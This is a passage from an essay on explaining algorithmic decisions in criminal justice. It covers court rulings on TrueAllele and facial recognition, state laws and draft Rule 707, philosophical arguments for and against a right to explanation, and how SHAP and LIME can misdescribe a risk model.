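Three of the best-known cases concern the same program, TrueAllele, which the company Cybergenetics sells for samples that are too mixed or too faint for traditional analysis. Its main output is a likelihood ratio:

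LR = P(DNA data if the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data if an unrelated person contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty, or even to have contributed, because those probabilities also depend on the other evidence.

In *Commonwealth v. Foley* (2012), a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld a state trooper's murder conviction. Three experts had interpreted the DNA from under the victim's fingernails, and their estimates of the odds against a coincidental match ranged from 13,000 to one to 189 billion to one. The highest came from a program called TrueAllele. The defence had reason to ask which assumptions caused the gap, and it objected that outside scientists could not test a program with secret code. The court rejected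 this objection. According to Criminal Legal News, it accepted the argument of TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, that the best test of a program is a validation study, in which scientists run it on samples whose contributors they already know.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reached a similar result in *People v Wakefield* (2022). It held that the trial judge was entitled to admit TrueAllele's results after a Frye hearing, which tests whether scientists in the field generally accept a method. It also held that the defence had no right to the source code, either for that hearing or to confront the witnesses at trial. A concurring judge suggested that a future court could grant access under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. The New York Appellate Digest (2022) treats that as an open question.

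A New Jersey appeals court had reached the opposite decision a year earlier in *State v. Pickett*. Police had arrested Corey Pickett and another man after a fatal shooting, and found a revolver and a ski mask. Crowell & Moring's *New Jersey Appeals Court Rules That Defendant Can Review the Proprietary DNA* (2021) recounts that the DNA samples from these objects were unsuitable for traditional analysis, and that TrueAllele linked them to Pickett. The court ordered that an independent defence expert could examine TrueAllele's source code before the hearing on whether to admit the results. Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief in support of access, welcomed the decision in *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021).

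The New Jersey judges criticised *Foley* and wrote that later courts had built a "house of cards" by repeating its point about validation without examining it. Under their ruling, a defendant who wants to see the code must still show a particular need for it, and the court weighs that need against the company's interest in secrecy.

The two sides disagree about what testing can reveal. A validation study can show how often a program errs on the kinds of samples it includes. It may miss a fault that appears only in unusual samples, or a step in the code that departs from the published method. The defence expert Nathaniel Adams found such a step in New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool after the disclosure order in *United States v. Johnson*. The program discarded some of the DNA data under certain conditions, and the laboratory had not mentioned this in its published account. The medical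 examiner's office defended the program. Nobody outside the laboratory could have objected to that step without seeing the code, so on this point *Pickett* is more convincing than *Foley*.

Still, source code alone does not explain a result. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. A good expert with enough time may be able to say whether the program does what its maker claims, and perhaps whether it handles small samples badly. Explaining why it gave a particular ratio for Pickett's ski mask would take further work on that sample. Under a protective order, Pickett himself might see none of the code and hear only the expert's conclusions.

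### The trade-secret argument

A trade secret is information that is valuable partly because competitors do not have it, and its owner loses legal protection if it becomes public. Companies argue that each disclosure to a defence team risks a leak to a rival, and that fewer firms would invest in forensic software if any defendant could demand the code. They also argue that the defence does not need the code because it can read the validation studies.

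Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, answered these arguments in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She argues that courts should not let companies use trade secrecy to withhold relevant evidence from criminal defendants. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from taking a company's ideas, whereas a defendant wants to test the evidence. If a leak is a danger, the judge can issue a protective order, as civil courts routinely do even when the parties are direct competitors. Wexler also objects to making defendants prove that they need the information, because it is hard to show what is wrong with a document they have never seen.

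The companies' worry has some basis, because a judge who punishes a leak cannot reverse it. But it justifies strict terms of access rather than no access. The court in *Pickett* largely took this approach, although it still required defendants to show a need. It relied on *State v. Chun*, a 2008 New Jersey case about a breath-testing device, for the principle that the state errs on the side of disclosure when a company's interests conflict with an accused person's.

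Wexler's reply deals with secrecy, so it does not help when the software is too complex to follow, as a neural network is.

### Facial recognition

In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the prosecution to disclose information about the facial recognition software and database used to identify a robbery suspect. A New Jersey detective had sent an image from a security camera to the New York police, whose search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him out from photographs. The defence had also asked about error rates, changes made to the image before the search, and the qualifications of the analyst who picked the match.

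The defence can use the answers to these requests without understanding the neural network. If an analyst had sharpened a blurred face or chosen Arteaga from a long list of candidates, the defence could challenge the identification on that basis. A list of the other candidates could also point to another suspect. But the defence still would not learn which features of Arteaga's face had produced the match.

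The defence must also know that a search took place, and as *Reyes* showed, the prosecution may never mention the software at trial.

### Idaho's law on pretrial tools

A 2019 Idaho statute goes further than any of these rulings, but it covers only tools that courts use to decide on bail and pretrial release conditions. It requires every such tool to be transparent and defines what that involves.

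The first clause opens the tool's records to public inspection, auditing and testing. It covers the documents and data that the builder used to create or validate the tool, later records, and the written policies on its use. Anyone can ask for these, including a researcher or a journalist, so a defendant may benefit from work that others have already done. The clause does not require the state to test the tool.

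The second clause lets a party to the case review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score if a court has considered the tool or an expert witness has relied on it. The third clause prevents builders and users from claiming trade secrecy to block a party's access to the records on how the tool was built and validated. The statute's definition of a pretrial risk assessment tool includes printed grids and schedules as well as software.

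The second clause comes closest to a right to an explanation, because when a tool uses a points table, the calculation explains the result. In Idaho, the 23-year-old woman with another person's arrest on her record could demand the calculation and show that her label resulted from the error.

If the model is complex, a court could comply fully with Idaho's statute by giving the defendant a record of perhaps millions of multiplications, which would tell her almost nothing. The statute does not require the tool to be simple enough to read. Garrett and Rudin's proposed right to interpretable models would add that requirement. The statute also would not have helped Loomis, whose dispute was about sentencing.

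### Newer state laws and federal guidance

State laws passed since then have focused on keeping a person in charge. A 2025 Virginia statute requires the responsible official to make decisions on pretrial release, prosecution, sentencing, probation and parole, among others. Defendants may challenge an AI tool's recommendation in any way the law already permits, so the statute gives them no new right to information. The judge in *Loomis* would have complied with it easily, since he made the decision himself and gave reasons besides the risk score.

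California and Utah require police to disclose when AI helped to write a report. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires departments to keep the first AI draft. The defence can compare that draft with the final report, but cannot learn from it why the software produced that wording.

A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 sets minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Uses presumed to be high-impact include identifying suspects and assessing individuals' risk for law enforcement. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them and provide human oversight. They must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026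 to adopt these practices, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive them. The memorandum does not bind state courts or local police, who handle most American criminal cases.

The 2025 memorandum does not require agencies to explain a result. The 2024 version required agencies to notify people of adverse decisions involving AI, with some exceptions, and encouraged agencies to explain those decisions. The 2025 version left out both provisions, so people may not know that there is an AI-based decision they could appeal.

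### Proposed Rule 707

The most detailed American proposal about AI evidence is still a draft. When an expert witness relies on software in federal court, Rule 702 requires the party calling the expert to show that the method is reliable. But the rule may not apply if nobody offers an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), says that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

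The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability standards to AI output offered without an expert. The public commented on the first version between August 2025 and February 2026. Some thought it premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to publish it for further comment until it had consulted technical experts. Its parent committee agreed in June to take no action for now, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

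Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The accompanying note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should in most cases find that its reliability has not been shown. But a prosecutor could still get such a result before the jury by having an expert describe how the system learned and by proving, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

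Another passage of the note comes closer to requiring an explanation of the result. Under it, judges should consider whether the other side has received enough information about "how and why the process works", including what a human expert would have had to disclose. In federal criminal cases, human experts must disclose the reasons for their opinions. A judge could read the note as calling for something similar from AI, although it lists this as a consideration, not a condition.

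Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the rule's many exceptions are well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad. His approach would stop the officer from quoting ChatGPT unless an exception applied, but it would not require anyone to find out why ChatGPT had named the defendant.

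### Access without reasons

The table compares what each measure requires.

| Measure | Disclosure | Testing | Human review | Explanation of the individual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* (2016) | Warnings, but not the formula | No | Judge must give independent reasons | No |
| *Pickett* (2021) | Source code, if the defence shows a need | Defence expert may test | No | No |
| *Arteaga* (2023) | Details of the software and database | No | No | No |
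| Idaho (2019) | Records and data, open to the public | Allowed, not required | No | The calculation only |
| Virginia (2025) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Federal memorandum (2025) | No duty to notify the person | Yes | Yes | No |
| Draft Rule 707 | Notice before trial | Evidence of reliability | No | Expert ordinarily explains how the system produced the evidence |

American courts rely on each side to examine the other's evidence, which partly explains the last column. When the rules help defendants at all, they mostly provide material that a defence expert can use to try to work out what happened. If the expert is skilled and the program fairly simple, the defendant may end up with a better explanation than any official letter would have given, but if the public defender is overworked, nobody may have time to read the file.

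The *Pickett* order and draft Rule 707 both concern evidence that a party wants to use at trial, but most American defendants plead guilty before trial. The federal evidence rules also do not govern bail hearings, search warrants or sentencing, so Rule 707 would not cover most uses of risk scores.

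## Why might a person judged by an algorithm be owed an explanation?

American law mostly gives a defendant material to examine, and the European right to an explanation may not yet bind the police. Whether either falls short depends on what the state owes a person it has scored. She might want an explanation of what the tool used and how it reached the score, or a justification, meaning reasons to think the decision was right. These can differ, since a judge could justify holding a 23-year-old by pointing to her age and her arrests even if the software had scored her on her postcode.

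Supporters of a mandate have several arguments, and only some of them need a faithful explanation. A good justification would satisfy others.

### Finding mistakes

One argument is that an explanation helps people find errors in their criminal records. The state should not lock people up because of false information, and the person a record describes is often best placed to spot it. But a defendant who has an hour with her lawyer cannot check every answer in a COMPAS questionnaire with equal care. To focus on the errors that mattered, she needs to know which entries the tool used and how much each one counted, so the state owes her that information. If she learned that arrests counted heavily, for example, she could check those first and might find one that was somebody else's.

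How strong a claim this gives her depends on why errors matter. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, compare several theories of fair procedure and ask what each implies for explanations. On the economic theory of the American judge Richard Posner, a good procedure minimises a sum:

total cost = cost of wrong decisions + cost of running the procedure

If explanations matter only because they prevent errors, a defendant has no right to one as such. A court could refuse one whenever producing it would cost more than the errors it prevented, as it might for most minor offences. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a wrong decision does a person a moral injury that savings elsewhere cannot cancel out. He concluded that people have a right to procedures that protect them from this injury, although not to the most accurate procedure whatever the cost.

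Both theories depend on the explanation accurately reflecting how the model reached its result. If the explanation lists a person's arrests when the model relied on her postcode, she will spend the hearing addressing the wrong factor.

Defendants can recognize an arrest that isn't theirs without technical training, so for errors in the record it matters less that, as critics point out, few defendants or lawyers can audit software. A stronger objection is that once a defendant has found the false entry, the court can correct it and run the tool again without explaining anything. For these errors, an explanation mainly helps defendants know where to look. It could do more when the fault is in the tool itself.

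Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues (2025), four members of Europol's Innovation Lab, make a practitioners' version of this argument in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, a review of explanation methods for police work. They argue that not using these methods is riskier than using and improving them. Police rely on AI output in more and more decisions, but the ability to explain that output often lags behind. Without the methods, officers would act on results when nobody had examined how the system produced them.

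The review's examples come from image recognition. One program mistook a banana for a handgun. A heatmap of the pixels that most influenced the result highlighted the finger that seemed to be pulling a trigger. Another program, trained to recognise pistols, responded largely to the background of the picture, whereas the heatmap for a newer model centred on the gun and the hand. The review also considers who benefits from an explanation when facial recognition prompts a police stop. A fugitive who knows he is wanted learns little from one, but a person stopped by mistake has good reason to want it.

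Zocholl and colleagues concede that no known method is guaranteed to fully reflect how a model works, and they show four methods producing four clearly different heatmaps for the same image and result. They also warn that an impressive explanation can lead an officer to trust a wrong output. Their claim about the larger risk is a judgement, since the review does not compare forces that used the methods with forces that did not. The claim is most convincing for developers, who can treat a heatmap as a clue, retrain the model and see whether it improves. A defendant cannot test an explanation this way, so she needs a better guarantee that it is true. A police force could also avoid both unexplained outputs and doubtful explanations by using a model that people can read, or no model.

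### Contesting the decision

A person may want to challenge a decision even when every fact in the file is correct. The argument is that anyone whose liberty is at stake has a right to contest the decision, that nobody can contest grounds they do not know, and that a score that influenced the judge is one of those grounds. Loomis, for example, could check his answers but could not dispute how COMPAS had used them.

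Some philosophers think the chance to argue back has value even if it never changes a result. On what Metikoš and van Domselaar call the dignitarian view, a defendant is a reasoning person whom the court should consult, and a court that processes her without letting her respond treats her as an object. A related theory, which they call relational, is about how officials treat people in practice, including whether the court listened to the defendant and addressed her in terms she could follow.

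Neither theory clearly requires a faithful explanation. Parties in court argue about the reasons a judge gives, and nobody investigates what went on in the judge's head. Even if unfaithful, a plausible account of the score would give the defendant something to argue about, and a kindly worded one might make her feel respected. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a tool could discriminate by ethnicity while the court gave courteous explanations saying it did not. They conclude that an explanation has to be specific to the case and faithful, because otherwise a defendant can take part in the procedure without a real chance of correcting the outcome.

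They are right, and the argument from respect arguably supports the same conclusion. If a defendant is given a reason that played no part in her score, rebutting it doesn't let her contest the actual decision, and it would be odd to say she had been taken seriously.

However, a justification is enough for her to contest some parts of the decision. If the judge says that she is likely to miss court because she has no fixed address, she can produce a tenancy agreement without knowing how the software works. She needs a faithful explanation to challenge the weight the judge gave to the score.

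### Planning ahead: Vredenburgh's argument

The most developed philosophical case for a right to explanation is Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022), which argues that everyone subject to a powerful institution needs what it calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to tell decision-makers about their interests when the rules are written, adjust their behaviour to the rules, and hold officials to account for mistakes and unfairness. The article opens with someone who lacks this, Josef K., the hero of Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Police arrest him, and the authorities execute him a year later without his ever learning the charge or the rules of the process.

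Vredenburgh uses an account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which a right limits what decision-makers may do. To establish one, an argument has to show three things:

1. The limit protects an important and widely shared interest that is under threat.
2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
3. Its costs are ones that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

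The interest in an explanation is especially important in hierarchical institutions that people cannot leave, and a criminal court is one of the clearest examples. Many philosophers hold that punishment is legitimate only if people had a fair chance to avoid it by following the rules, a chance they don't have when the rules are opaque.

An opponent could object to the second step by saying that people need only evidence of wrongdoing, which may be easier to provide. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, an American job applicant whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no parent with legal training, and would not have known what the score stood for or whether it was worth measuring. They would need the employer's reasons for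 using the test before they could object to it.

Vredenburgh would have decision-makers explain the relevant rules in general terms and give the main reasons for them, rather than disclose the model's calculations. They would also share what is known about how people in general can achieve the outcome the rules reward. Many people could not use this information without help, so they would also get free experts, much as defendants get legal aid. A prisoner preparing for parole might learn that the board looks for a low risk of violence and why it does so. She might also learn that people who complete a certain course and find work are less likely to reoffend, and could act on that.

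Explanations help people plan more with some tools than with others. A prisoner who fully understood the COMPAS violence formula would find that her record of work and education was almost the only part she could change. The explanation would not help her to plan, but it would show that she has little room to improve her score, and she might reasonably complain about that.

A simple explanation may be too inaccurate to use, while a detailed one may be too hard to understand, and tailoring explanations to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh replies that explaining the general rules is often enough. Australia's government sent many people mistaken welfare debt notices because its software calculated debts as if people had earned their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with seasonal work could see what had gone wrong without an individual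 explanation.

Vredenburgh's argument requires true explanations, but only at the level of rules. Vredenburgh says false explanations are useless or harmful, but accepts that an agency may sometimes use a complex model and explain it with a simpler set of rules that approximates it. That is risky in a criminal case, because the simple rules and the model may disagree about the defendant. Vredenburgh sets a stricter test for high-stakes decisions that impose harms. An institution may not use an opaque procedure for them if people get no opportunity to understand how to conform to the rules. Most uses of risk scores in sentencing and parole would have to pass this test.

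### The court's duty to give reasons

Courts, unlike most users of algorithms, have a duty to give reasons for their decisions. The European Court of Human Rights reads the right to a fair trial, in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, as including a right to a reasoned judgment. The judge has to deal with arguments that could decide the case, but need not answer every point. Reasons let the losing side see that the court heard its arguments and work out whether to appeal. They also make it harder for a judge to act on a whim.

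One argument is that if a score helped to decide the case, the reasons for the decision include the reasons for the score. A judge who writes "the tool rates her as high risk" but cannot say why has passed on a conclusion without the reasoning behind it. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, no case law yet settles what Article 6 requires of a judge who uses AI.

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court dealt with the problem by requiring the judge to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The reasons then look complete on paper, but the court had no need of the score if it made no difference to the sentence. If it did make a difference, perhaps by persuading a doubtful judge to choose prison, the judgment conceals one of its grounds.

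Judges routinely rely on methods they could not reproduce, such as a pathologist's examination, and a defender of risk scores can cite this in their support. But a pathologist can come to court, give reasons and answer questions, so the judge can say why the evidence was convincing. If nobody can explain the software and answer questions about it, the judge can say only that it has usually been right. That may be a respectable reason, provided that someone has tested the tool on people like the defendant.

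A judge can therefore often meet the duty to give reasons with a justification. The judge might write that the tool has a good record locally, that the rest of the file supports the same conclusion, and that the risk is too great for release. But a justification is not enough when the defence makes a specific objection that could change the outcome, for instance that the tool counted one incident twice. The judge has to answer that objection, and can do so only with a faithful account of how the tool produced the score.

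### Public control

A risk score depends on policy decisions that look technical. The points table that scored the 23-year-old woman counts arrests because somebody chose them over convictions, so a person whom the police arrested but never charged gets a point. Somebody also set the threshold for "high risk" at 4. With a threshold of 3, she would have kept the label even after the court corrected her record. The designers of COMPAS made a similar choice when they labelled the top three of its ten scores as high, so roughly three in ten members of the reference group count as high risk, however dangerous the group is.

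In a democracy, people who answer to the public should make such choices, and the public cannot oversee choices it does not know about. According to the research group MINT's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that those who govern must exercise power in ways the public can know about and challenge, and that opaque computer systems may make this impossible. Vredenburgh points to American administrative law as an existing model. Before making a new rule, an agency usually has to publish the proposal with its reasons and invite comments.

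For this, the public needs a true description of the general design and a justification of the choices in it, but not an explanation of any individual's score. Idaho's law on pretrial tools, which lets anyone inspect the design records, serves this purpose better than a letter to each defendant would.

### The case against a right to explanation

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, there is no such right. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific decision by an official body, a right based on public reason (the idea that a state must justify its power in terms its citizens can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that these rights are unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what people want than some alternative.

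Examples of all three problems are easy to find in criminal justice. An explanation of the false arrest is unnecessary if the court can correct the record and rerun the tool. Perhaps nobody can accurately explain why a neural network picked a certain mugshot. Error rates are better evidence of racial bias than individual explanations.

Karlan and Kugelberg add that supporters demand more justification for automated decisions than they do in similar areas of policy based on social or natural science. For instance, governments use economic forecasts and epidemic models that few citizens could follow, and those can affect far more lives than a bail score.

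They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision about an individual, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

This last step is the weakest when applied to criminal justice. Many procedural rights matter in only a minority of cases. Most defendants would get the same verdict without cross-examining a particular witness, but courts allow it because nobody knows beforehand which witness is mistaken. The comparison with economic forecasts is also weaker than it looks, because an interest rate applies to everyone, while a court that detains a woman has made a decision about her, and criminal courts already have to give individual reasons for many such decisions. A supporter of the mandate can also accept that some tools cannot be explained and say that courts should not use them.

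Still, Karlan and Kugelberg's argument seriously weakens the case for a general right to explanation that covers every algorithm. A narrower legal rule for decisions about liberty does not depend on that general right, but its supporters have to show what an explanation adds to a correction, an audit or an appeal.

Another objection is that people are owed an accurate and fair decision, and that an explanation is at best a means to that end. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes and doubts that they can supply the kind of explanation the moral arguments call for. If a readable tool would lead a court to detain 30 people in every 1,000 who would have stayed out of trouble, and an opaque tool 20, choosing the readable one means jailing ten more people needlessly. A clear explanation seems unlikely to make up for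 that. In practice, however, readable tools are often no less accurate.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that accuracy is an average. The 20 people whom the better tool gets wrong still have an interest in showing that they are among them, and the tool's good record will count against them when they try. The second is that outcomes reveal least about wrongful detention, the mistake that an innocent defendant fears. If a court releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone finds out, but if it detains someone who would have done nothing, nobody learns of the mistake, because she had no chance to prove the prediction wrong. Researchers can estimate the number of such errors from similar people whom courts released, but they cannot say who was wrongly detained.

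These replies show that outcome statistics leave something out, but not that an explanation can supply it, and an unfaithful explanation could not. The objection also holds up because nobody can tell how often a tool is wrong from reading one explanation, however good. A mandate therefore cannot replace testing.

### Do human judges explain themselves any better?

Some sceptics say the demand for explanation holds machines to a standard people do not meet. Much of the evidence about people goes back to Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

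In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words before doing a word association task. Learning the pairs raised the rate of the answers they were meant to prompt from 10% to 20%. For example, students who had learned "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. They said they chose it because it was the best-known brand or because their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often do not observe their own reasoning. Instead, they work out a likely cause of their answer and report that, and they are sometimes right by luck.

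The researchers acknowledged limits to these results. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly, and the experiments did not show that people could never be accurate. Newer work is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues asked people how much weight they had given to each feature of the options they chose between, and compared the answers with weights estimated from their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across the studies, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that the stocking experiment tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision-making, which is different from knowing the process.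 None of these experiments involved judges deciding cases, but they suggest that a judge's account of her own thinking deserves some trust, though not complete trust.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) use doubts of this kind to accuse regulators of a double standard. People explain actions by citing beliefs and goals. We can explain why Mary stays at home on Saturday by saying that she is saving for a house, without describing her brain cells. Judges explain their decisions in the same way, and this meets the law's requirements. But many proposals for AI would require access to the system's inner workings, which courts have never demanded of a human being. Zerilli and colleagues fear that this requirement will keep better tools out of the fields that would gain most from them. They do not oppose a right to explanation, but they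 want it to require the kind of reasons that people give each other.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises in order to attack it: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker, and that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Someone who accepts the first premise can still doubt the second, because the reasons a judge gives in court serve a purpose that has little to do with revealing what happened in the judge's mind.

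A judge's written reasons are the legal basis of the decision. Suppose a judge refuses bail because of a bad mood, but gives two arrests as the reason. If the defence shows that one of the arrests belongs to somebody else, an appeal court can set the decision aside without asking about the mood. The reasons also commit the judge in later cases. If the next defendant has the same record and goes free, the first defendant's lawyer will want to know what the difference was. A judge who cannot find a lawful reason to write down is supposed to decide the other way.

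This safeguard has limits. A prejudiced judge can write reasons that survive an appeal, and appeal courts often defer to the judge who heard the case. Juries in England and the United States normally give no reasons for their verdicts. But when judges do give reasons, those reasons have consequences even if they don't describe how the judge actually reached the decision.

A post-hoc explanation of a machine's output, by contrast, does not constrain the model's later scores. Suppose the woman receives the unfaithful sheet, which names her age and her arrests instead of her postcode. She proves that one arrest is not hers. The court corrects the record and runs the model again, but her score stays high even though she has refuted the stated reason. The next defendant may have the same age and number of arrests but a different postcode, and get a low score. The sheet was useful only as a description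 of what the model did, and that description was false.

That is why the comparison with judges does not justify unfaithful explanations. An algorithm could also repeat a hidden fault in thousands of cases, while a judge's bad mood affects only the people in court that day.

Lawmakers could make a machine's explanation binding by requiring the court to disregard a score if the defendant disproves one of the reasons given for it. An official would then have to adopt those reasons as her own and defend them, and it would matter less whether they described how the model worked. But the reasons would then be a human justification of the decision, and if they were good enough to support it, the court could have reached the same decision without the score. A simple points table doesn't need this requirement, because the table that explains the score is also the rule that produced it.

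## How can an explanation look right and still misdescribe the model?

When nobody can follow a model, an agency has to explain it by altering something in a person's file, running the model again and seeing whether the result changes. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all do this, and each condenses many runs into a few numbers or a sentence. But very different models can produce the same summary, and a reader will usually imagine a simple model.

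### How the methods work

LIME uses a simple weighted sum to approximate the model's outputs for one person and others like them. It makes many altered copies of the person's file, perhaps with a slightly higher age or one fewer arrest, and runs the model on each. It then finds the weights that best reproduce the model's outputs, counting the copies most like the original more heavily, and presents those weights as the explanation. A weight of 0.1 on arrests means that, among people like this one, the model's predicted risk rises by about 0.1 with each extra arrest. An engineer has to decide how different the copies may be, and the weights can depend on that choice.

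SHAP borrows a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from a baseline, the model's average output over a reference group, and accounts for the gap between that baseline and the person's own result. Imagine a file with every entry blank, into which someone copies the person's real entries one at a time. For each entry that is still blank, SHAP substitutes values from people in the reference group and averages the outputs. Every new entry moves this average, and the input gets credit for the move. The size of the move depends on which entries came earlier, so SHAP takes the mean over every possible order. In symbols:

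φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j) − v(J) ]

Here φⱼ is the credit for input j, and d is the number of inputs. J is a set of inputs already filled in, |J| is its size, and the sum runs over every such set that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the average output when the inputs in J have the person's own values and the rest come from the reference group. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in J come before j. The credits always add up to the person's result minus the baseline. Seven inputs give 128 sets to average over, but 137 inputs give too many for any computer, so the software uses a sample.

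To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for a small change to a person's file that would give a different label, then reports it: "With one fewer arrest, you would not have been high risk." Ideally this is the smallest such change, but most software searches by trial and error and cannot guarantee that a smaller one doesn't exist.

### Two models with one explanation

Suppose a tool uses two yes/no inputs, a prior arrest and being under 25. Each is true of half the people, independently of the other, so a quarter of people fall into each row of this table. Two models assign these risks:

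| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Prior arrest only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Under 25 only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A woman with both gets 0.8 from either model, 0.3 above the baseline of 0.5. The two inputs can be filled in in only two orders, with the arrest before her age or after it. In each model, the average is the same whether only her age or only her arrest is filled in, so the same figure applies to both orders.

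| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One entry filled in | (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65 | (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45 |
| Credit for the arrest if it goes in first | 0.65 − 0.5 = +0.15 | 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 |
| Credit for the arrest if it goes in second | 0.8 − 0.65 = +0.15 | 0.8 − 0.45 = +0.35 |
| SHAP credit, the mean of the two | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Her age gets +0.15 as well, so her explanation is identical under both models.

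Suppose the arrest was somebody else's, and the court labels anyone with a risk of 0.4 or more as high risk. Correcting the record puts her in the "under 25 only" row. Her risk falls to 0.5 under Model A, so she keeps the label, but to 0.1 under Model B, so she loses it. She cannot tell from the explanation which model she faces, so she does not know whether the error is worth contesting. She might read "+0.15" as the amount the arrest added to her risk and expect a risk of 0.65 once it was removed. That would be wrong under both models, even though SHAP calculated the credit correctly.

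Model B is peculiar because it gives the highest risk to people with neither factor, but a more sensible model can cause the same problem. Nobody would think it odd that youth and an arrest matter mainly in combination, so a model might give 0.8 to people with both factors and 0.4 to everyone else. Its average is again 0.5, and SHAP again gives +0.15 for each input. With a cut-off of 0.45, correcting the arrest would remove the label under this model but not under Model A.

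LIME has a different problem with Model B, where the weight on the arrest depends on which rows the engineer includes. If the engineer counts all four rows equally, the weight is −0.1, as if an arrest made people safer. If the engineer leaves out the "neither" row because it is the least like her, the weight is +0.7. Under Model A, the weight is 0.3 either way.

A counterfactual does better here. "Without the arrest, you would not have been high risk" is true of Model B and false of Model A, and it tells her what she needs to know. But under Model B, she also would not have been high risk if she were 25. If she were told only about her age, she would have no reason to look at the arrest.

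*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a real prisoner in a similar position. Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had turned him down. He could not get the decision changed, because he could not show that the error had affected his score. He had no explanation of how the score worked, and a sheet of SHAP credits might not have been enough to show the error's effect.

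### What an explanation rules out

A person who receives an explanation wants to know how the model would treat other cases, such as someone else's or her own with a corrected file. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) worked out when an explanation can help with that in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (first posted August 2025, revised November 2026). In their analysis, the recipient already knows the type of model, such as a decision tree, and the result it gave her. Many possible models fit both facts, and these form the set F_predict. The ones that also fit her explanation form the set F_explain, which is either smaller than F_predict or the same size.

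Next, pick some other people at random and list every pattern of results that the models in each group could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that the second list is shorter than the first:

P( patterns from F_explain ⊊ patterns from F_predict ) > 0

The symbol ⊊ means that everything on the left is also on the right, but not the reverse. If an explanation is uninformative, it rules out none of the patterns that were possible before it. A true explanation can still be uninformative. For example, one that only repeated the score would be perfectly faithful but useless.

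The researchers applied the definition to SHAP, counterfactuals, gradient explanations and anchors. A gradient explanation shows how fast the output changes with a very small change in each input. An anchor is a rule that fits the person, such as "under 25 with two or more arrests", along with the share of matching people who get the same label.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
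|---|---|---|
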